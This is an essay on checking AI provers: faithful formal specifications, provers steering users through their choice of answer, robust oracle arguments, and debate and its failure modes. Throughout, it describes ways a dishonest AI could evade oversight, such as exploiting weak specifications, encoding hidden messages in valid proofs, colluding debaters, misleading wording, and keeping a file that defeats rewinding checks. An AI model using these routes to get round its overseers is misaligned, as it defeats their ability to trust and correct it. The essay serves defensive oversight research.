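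The prover may also have written the statement, since formalising requirements is slow work that overseers would like to delegate. If it writes the program first, the specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a model's specification passed verification on an incorrect program. For each of the three models tested, more than half of these specifications were wrong because of the faulty code (82% for GPT-5.5), and the rest were merely too weak.

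A formal specification can fail to capture what the overseer cares about without any dishonesty by the model. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a model trained to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, and in 51 it couldn't be verified. Only four were trivial specifications of the kind one might expect from a model trying to cheat. But an overseer who relies on a weak specification is at risk whatever the reason for its weakness, and a later prover could exploit it on purpose.

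### How often formal statements miss their target

Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method for writing verified programs in Dafny. A Dafny program can include postconditions, which are requirements on its output, and the verifier checks that the code meets them. On a standard set of 164 simple programming problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had checked only things such as whether the program terminates.

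Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. This test checks only form, so a meaningful postcondition can fail it. The example in the prompt, copied from the original method, also had no postcondition, so the model roughly followed what it was shown. Even so, readers may take "99.1% verified" to mean that the programs are correct.

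Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects programs without such a reference. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may come from the translation out of Dafny or from the tests themselves. They then checked the specifications of 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, partly by running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 (41%) passed every check, so by this standard most of the working programs had specifications that didn't match the requirement.

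Earlier tools had the same problem. *Path2Spec* (2026) found that a large fraction of the verified specifications from an older tool running on GPT-3.5 had either no postcondition or one that is always true. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of checking that a list's length is at least zero, which is always true.

Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two AI judges agreed that the translation was faithful for only 57.7% of the statements. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that Lean had accepted but the judges had not. By majority, they confirmed 54 as real errors, or 23.8% of all the statements.

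When the agent could read Lean's error messages and try again, it produced more translations that the judges accepted, but also more well-formed ones that they rejected. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With error messages, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 and rejected 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it may change its meaning. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations when the agent took one or two steps, but only 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably explain part of that difference.

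This kind of editing can remove the mistake an overseer is looking for. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times higher. One of the main causes was that some mistaken steps wouldn't compile, so the system quietly corrected them.

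Newer models make far fewer mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, Lean accepted about 95% of the translations and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83%. An AI review classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as real errors, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both tested models may have been trained on the textbooks.

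Accidental mistranslation may therefore become a minor problem, although that doesn't help if the translator is dishonest. As errors become rarer, the judge's warnings also become less useful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are. Overseers who see eleven false alarms for every real error will be tempted to ignore all the warnings.

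### Who compares the statement with the claim

Anthropic's lattice papers show that a formal proof can get very little human checking. When Martin reported on them, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. AI was also used to write the Lean code, according to Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026). I know of no evidence that any of the statements is wrong. But the attack takes far too much computation to run, so a formal proof is the main quick way to check it. Such proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and it often takes a human expert to tell whether the theorem is stated correctly.

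The comparison is much easier for a famous theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of that, but a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. That check takes a few minutes, and people settled on the statement centuries before there was a prover to influence it.

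New results rarely have such short and familiar statements. For a recent result about the Riemann zeta function, two Anthropic mathematicians examined Claude's work in addition to the formal check. Authors can also make the comparison easier for outsiders. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main formal statements, so readers know exactly what to compare. If one of those statements is wrong, the theorem is "true and off target".

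### Choosing among valid answers

Even if a formal statement is perfect, when several answers satisfy it the prover can influence its users by choosing which one to give them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed this in two 2010 blog posts, including *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a homomorphic encryption proposal.

In the other post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano warns that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also contain an encoded threat, and the verifier would still accept it. If a long proof has a thousand places where the prover can choose between two equally valid wordings, those choices can encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

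Christiano's remedy is to leave the AI no choice about what the users see. If a problem has only one correct answer, a program can check the answer and show it to the users only if it is correct. Otherwise, the program can check the AI's proof, discard it and tell the users only whether it was valid. The program must also report at a fixed time, such as exactly ten minutes after the question, so that the AI can't send information by varying how long it takes.

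Users often need the answer itself, and Christiano showed how to get it from yes-or-no questions. Suppose the only valid proofs are 0101, 0110 and 1100. The users first ask whether there is a proof of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and get their first yes at length 4. Then they find the digits one at a time:

1. Is there a proof that begins with 0? Yes.
2. With 00? No, so it begins with 01.
3. With 010? Yes.
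4. With 0100? No, so the proof is 0101.

The users always get the shortest proof or, if several are equally short, the first of these in numerical order. A more elaborate version adds random constraints until only one valid answer remains, and needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

The program checks every proof, so the AI can lie only by answering no when it has found one. If it wanted the users to receive 1100, it could pretend that no proof begins with 0 and answer honestly from then on. To prevent this, Christiano proposed putting each question to a new AI system, freeing it if it finds a proof and destroying it if it doesn't. He argued that each system would care more about its own release than about anything it could achieve by lying.

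Commenters objected that similar AI systems could coordinate without communicating, since each could work out what the others would do. They might all commit to a plan before knowing which of them would have to be destroyed for it. Others doubted that anyone could build an AI whose goals stay fixed on its own release, especially if it can modify itself. Christiano thought building one would be much easier than giving an AI good values. He later accepted the objection about coordination, however, and added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

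*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 blog post, replaces the threats with interactive proofs. The AI then has to prove its "no" answers too, such as the claim that no valid proof of length 4 begins with 00. Interactive proofs with statistical soundness exist for claims like this, so the AI can't steer the users to 1100 and must either lead them to 0101 or fail to prove its answers. The post's author worries that the AI could still push the users towards a different plan by refusing to answer some questions, and considers this a potentially fatal problem. The users could commit in advance to what they will ask after each possible response, but then they need to know what they want before they start. It is also unclear how much computation the prover would need.

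None of this helps if the formal statement itself is bad. In Christiano's example of a cure for cancer, if almost every treatment that meets the formal requirements would also wipe out humanity, then the first one in numerical order very probably would too.

Overseers who only want to know whether a statement is true can use the simplest version, in which the verifier reports one bit and deletes the proof. The drawback is that nobody can examine the proof later. But overseers who asked for a program or a design have to use what the prover sends, including the choices the prover made in it.

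### Narrowing the gap

The overseers can settle on the statement before they consult the prover, so that the prover can't fit the statement to a program it has already written. On Lean's leaderboard for AI systems, for example, people review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and comparator then checks the solutions automatically. But the prover can still search the statement for loopholes. The statement may also need new definitions, which someone has to check. The leaderboard largely avoids this extra checking by choosing problems that mostly use existing definitions.

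The overseers can also test whether the specification rejects bad cases. For the sorting program, they could try the wrong outputs from the table before anyone writes code, and each would expose a missing requirement. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested AI-written specifications for 110 Dafny programs. Dafny had to prove the expected result of each test from the specification alone, which it can't do if the postcondition is too weak. The method also included negative tests, which Dafny had to reject. A comparison with expert solutions found that 3.6% of the specifications that passed still had faults in edge cases, mostly because they allowed inputs they should have excluded.

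Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. A specification that requires correct sorting except for lists of 4,097 numbers would pass almost any set of tests. A prover that wrote the specification and knew the tests could choose an exception the tests miss, so the overseers should keep the tests secret from the prover.

A third option is to have two people or systems formalise the requirement independently, then use Lean to check that each version implies the other. This would expose the exception for 4,097 numbers unless both versions contained it. But the check is often inconclusive. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, the software proved 62% equivalent and couldn't settle the rest. Two authors can also make the same mistake, such as forgetting how Lean defines the inverse of a matrix. AI models tend to make similar errors to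 one another, so at least one author should be a person.

All three remedies work within the same model of the world. If both authors think of the sorting program as a function from lists to lists, neither will think to forbid it from sending the list to another computer, and no test of its output will reveal that it does. Running the program on a machine with no network connection would then be safer than continuing to improve the statement.

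## Claims that depend on human judgement

Nobody knows how to formally state many of the properties overseers care about. Whether a contract clause is fair, or a summary misleading, depends on what a competent person would say after reading it. Theorists model that person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A program can then mix ordinary steps, such as counting, with steps that ask the oracle whether a particular clause is fair.

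With enough time, the overseers could run such a program themselves by answering every question. They would rather have an AI prover run it by predicting people's answers, and prove the result to them while they answer only a few of the questions.

### Why ordinary succinct proofs do not extend

Ordinary proof systems turn "x and y are both true" into the product x × y, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 if either is 0. The product also has a value at x = 5 and y = 7, but that value, 35, means nothing in the original program. The verifier relies on such values because a false claim about polynomials fails at almost every random point, even if the program went wrong in only one place. A person who can judge clauses 1 to 10,000 still cannot judge a random point that corresponds to no clause.

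A proof system *relativises* if its guarantees still hold when everyone can consult the same arbitrary oracle. The best-known theorems about interactive proofs and PCPs do not relativise. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) showed in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that better methods can't fix this in general, because no succinct argument handles all computations that query a random oracle.

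Suppose a program asks an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Suppose also that the number is even, and that an honest prover can convince the verifier of this. If the answer to one randomly chosen question is then changed, the number becomes odd. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program with the old answer in place and send exactly the messages the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can detect the change only if it asks the oracle that question. If it asks 200 of the 10,000, it misses the change 98% of the time.

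This reasoning doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so hash trees, encryption and extra rounds make no difference. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, since cheating takes no more computation than answering honestly. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) builds on the same result to show that, in the random-oracle model, no general argument about oracle computations can keep the prover's evidence hidden from the verifier. Overseers who hope to check a confidential document without seeing it face a similar obstacle.

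### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

The program in that example is as fragile as possible, because changing a single answer reverses the result. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only less fragile programs. A program that asks ℓ questions is ε-robust if, for every input, changing at most εℓ of the answers leaves its output the same.

Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so the definition counts only deliberate changes to answers towards the limit. If a wrong answer about which country's law governs a contract changes the next thousand questions, that counts as one change. Formally, one changes some answers, works out which questions the program would ask next, changes some of the answers to those, and so on.

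Their argument system for robust programs has four steps:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover runs the program, lists every question with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
3. The prover gives a succinct argument that it knows a list with that root label, that the program would ask exactly those questions if it received those answers, and that the program would then accept.
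4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals the question and answer at each, and the verifier puts the same questions to a person. It rejects if any answer differs.

Step 3 treats the listed answers as data and shows that the conclusion follows from them, so it involves no human judgement. Step 4 tests whether most of those answers are right. If at most a fraction ε are wrong, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is the one people would have reached by answering every question.

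The word "knows" in step 3 matters because collisions exist, so the mere existence of a suitable list would prove very little. Chen and colleagues therefore use an argument of knowledge, which means that a procedure could extract the list from the prover by rerunning it. The prover is then committed to that list unless it can find a collision.

### A contract with 10,000 clauses

Suppose a contract passes if people would judge at least 9,500 of its 10,000 clauses clear, and ε is 1%. The verifier then needs 200 human judgements. If 1% of the prover's answers are false, the probability that none of the 200 checks catches one is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Chen and colleagues round the total soundness error up to ½.

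An error of 13% is far too high for an important claim, so the overseers have to repeat the protocol or check more positions in one run. Halving the soundness error takes about 69 more judgements. Reducing it to one in a million takes about 1,375 judgements in total, and reducing it to 2^−59, the figure from the earlier budget for live sessions, takes about 4,070. A computer can do the extra checks in an ordinary hash-tree argument in a fraction of a second, but each check here takes a person's time, which limits how small the error can be.

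The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the contract, so 1,375 judgements would also be enough for a million clauses. The method saves many more judgements on long documents.

However, a pass mark of 9,500 isn't robust for every contract. If people would judge exactly 9,499 clauses clear, one false answer can change the result. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires robustness only for the input at hand, but the overseers may not know how close that input is to the threshold. If up to 100 answers could be false, they can treat a result of "at least 9,500 clear clauses" as support for only "at least 9,400".

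In this simple case the overseers could do without a prover by reading 1,375 randomly chosen clauses and estimating the proportion that are clear. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a contract may define "delivery" in one of several ways, and the questions to ask about clause 9,000 may depend on which definition applies, so a person who jumped straight to that clause wouldn't know what to ask.

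### Doing without the hash function

Chen and colleagues also give two protocols with statistical soundness. These use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few positions of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every acceptable one. But the verifier doesn't have the string, and without a hash tree the prover could change it to suit the questions.

If the program fixes all its questions in advance, the prover can give an ordinary interactive proof that it has stated them correctly, and the verifier then asks a person the questions. If questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions. The checksum is long enough that no two lists within the permitted distance of the correct list share it, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't switch between them. But the checksum's length grows with the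 number of answers that may be wrong.

The table gives approximate resource requirements for a constant soundness error, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on hash length and question length. D is the depth of the program, d is the number of levels of questions, and n is the length of the input.

| Protocol | Soundness | Rounds | Verifier's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
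| Questions fixed in advance | Statistical | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Questions depend on answers | Statistical | d × D | d × (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
| Hash tree | Computational | Constant | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |

The term εℓD adds a lot to the verifier's work in the statistical versions. With a million judgements, ε = 1% and a depth of 1,000, it comes to ten million, whereas the hash-tree verifier's work hardly depends on the number of judgements. When there are several levels of questions, the statistical version also takes more of people's time.

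Guan and colleagues found a way to get statistical soundness with less work if the overseers control the machine the prover runs on. The verifier saves the prover's state just after it has fixed its answers, then restores that state before asking for each position. The restored state contains no record of earlier questions, so the prover has to answer each one as if from a fixed list. After one preparatory pass through the program, the verifier's time depends only on ε and the lengths of the input and output, up to logarithmic factors.

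This protects against a prover with unlimited computing power, but not against an AI system that can save a file the verifier doesn't restore along with everything else. The system can use that file to keep track of the questions and adapt its answers. Overseers would have to cut off its access to tools and storage for the whole session.

Guan and colleagues avoided cryptography partly because of recent AI results. They cite an October 2026 preprint that builds on the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and gives a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. If the algorithm is correct, the assumption behind pairing-based arguments is weaker than people thought, though perhaps not at the sizes in use.

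They also tested their protocol with a small image classifier as the human judge. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and was right for 59.4% of random views. The program asked it about up to 67 million views of one image and took a majority vote. The verifier needed 74 to 80 questions for a soundness error of 2^−40, because the vote on the median image would stay the same even if about 30% of the answers changed. If the vote could withstand changes to only 1% of the answers (ε = 1%), the same soundness error would require about 2,800 questions.

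Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a majority like this without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. They also selected 50 images that were robust enough. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol runs efficiently, but not that useful tasks are robust.

Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that are low-degree polynomials. These can be evaluated even at points that don't correspond to a meaningful question, so the verifier needs only one query, at a random point. Unlike a database, a person's judgement can't be extended into such a polynomial.

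### When people err together

All these theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. The protocol guarantees the result people would reach if they answered every question, including the questions they would get wrong.

Chen and colleagues see human error as a reason to want robust programs, since a result that depends on a few fallible answers isn't very reliable. They suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Majority voting works well when errors are independent. If each reader misjudges a clause with probability 10%, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if a clause is worded so that 70% of readers misjudge it, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time, and adding readers raises the error rate further.

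A capable prover that drafts the contract can look for wordings that people will misread. It can then commit to the wrong answers that people would give and pass every spot check. The checks measure agreement with people, so they can't detect a mistake that people share. The prover doesn't have to break the hash function or get lucky, and a robust program doesn't help if there are more misleading clauses than its margin allows.

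Ordinary disagreement can cause the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects an honest prover. An honest prover that wrongly predicts the human answer to only one in 200 questions passes all 200 checks only 37% of the time, and passes 1,375 checks about once in a thousand attempts. The overseers could allow a few mismatches, but they would need thousands of checks to distinguish reliably between an honest prover with 0.5% mismatches and a dishonest one with 1%.

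### When one clause decides

Robustness is also a strange assumption for the contract example that motivates this work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives this example and notes that misplaced commas have led to multimillion-dollar losses. If one bad clause can ruin a contract, the claim that every clause is acceptable isn't robust. A verifier that reads 200 of 10,000 clauses at random has a 2% chance of reading the bad one.

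Asking more people doesn't fix this. With five readers for each clause, there are 50,000 answers, but the prover can still hide the bad clause by falsifying three of them. So the program is robust only for ε below 0.006%, and 2/ε comes to more than 33,000 checks. Extra readers protect against random mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify.

A single hidden exception can defeat many safety properties, such as the absence of a backdoor in a program. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and whether redundancy can make more of them robust. I expect the answer to be discouraging for these safety properties.

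### Debate

A second prover makes it possible to handle fragile programs. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed an efficient version in which the honest debater does little more work than it takes to run the program. The number of human judgements stays the same regardless of the program's length.

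Suppose one debater claims that all 10,000 clauses are acceptable, and the other knows that clause 7,301 is not. The verifier can find it as follows:

1. The first debater says whether all of the first 5,000 clauses are acceptable. It says yes.
2. The second debater agrees, so the dispute must be about the other 5,000.
3. The first debater makes the same claim about clauses 5,001 to 7,500. The second disagrees, so they continue with that range.
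4. After about 14 rounds, only clause 7,301 is left, and a person reads it.

A single human judgement decides the debate, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This requires neither robustness nor a hardness assumption.

Debate requires at least one of the debaters to be honest. Chen and colleagues object that the two systems would also need similar abilities and the right incentives. If both are copies of the same dishonest model, the second may not mention a flaw in the first's output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the debaters against each other in a zero-sum game, so that each gains by exposing the other. In deployment, they would trust the first system's output unless the second points out a flaw, with no human involved, which is dangerous if the two have learned to cooperate.

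Relying on one judgement also makes debate more sensitive to shared human errors. A dishonest debater needs only one misleading clause, since it can steer the dispute towards a harmless clause that people would misread as harmful, whereas a prover facing spot checks needs enough such clauses to exceed the margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their results to judgements that vary at random, but this does not address wording that fools most readers.

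### Flaws that nobody can find

The honest debater in the example knows where the bad clause is. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the case where it doesn't, which became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the flaw.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 2,048-bit number N is prime, when it is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. The debater argues that no number from 2 to √N divides N, splits this range in half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The opponent knows that N isn't prime, because quick tests show this without finding a factor. But to say which half contains the factor, then which quarter, and so on for about a thousand rounds, the opponent would have to factor N. If it guesses,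 it will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide N, and lose.

Here the opponent could drop the dispute and present the quick test instead. In other cases, it may have good evidence that a claim is false, such as long experience with similar claims, but no argument that people could check step by step.

Computational hardness helps the dishonest debater here, whereas in a hash-tree argument it stops the prover from cheating, because the prover can't find a collision. The honest debater can't win the debate about N because it can't factor N, while the dishonest debater can write down its argument without knowing where the flaw is. Making both systems more capable may not help, because the dishonest debater can choose a larger number.

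Efficient debate avoids the problem by restricting what the debaters may argue about. The honest debater must be able to run the whole program itself, so that it can compare each step with its opponent's claims. Dividing N by every number up to √N would take about 2^1,024 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover that argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the corresponding limitation in practice is that the models must be able to write out reasoning that people could check with enough care, which rules out an AI system's well-founded intuitions.

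### Estimates instead of refutations

In 2025, the same three researchers responded to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each, not identify a false one. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

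Suppose an argument has a thousand necessary steps, and one is wrong but neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can still defeat the argument by giving each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability that all of them hold is only about 0.004%, so the argument hardly supports its conclusion. The prover gains little by disputing an estimate, because even if a step is certainly true, its estimate is only one percentage point too low.

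Under the same estimates, even a correct argument would fail if it had a thousand necessary steps. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. For a true claim, the honest prover must be able to find such an argument, perhaps by combining several independent lines of reasoning. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, and people still have to judge the smallest claims correctly. Training must also produce systems that play the game well, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

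Stability excludes much the same cases as robustness. If a single bad clause can ruin a contract, the argument for signing it depends on 10,000 separate judgements, and small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. For such a contract, the overseers would have to use the earlier form of debate and hope that one debater is honest, or have people read every clause.
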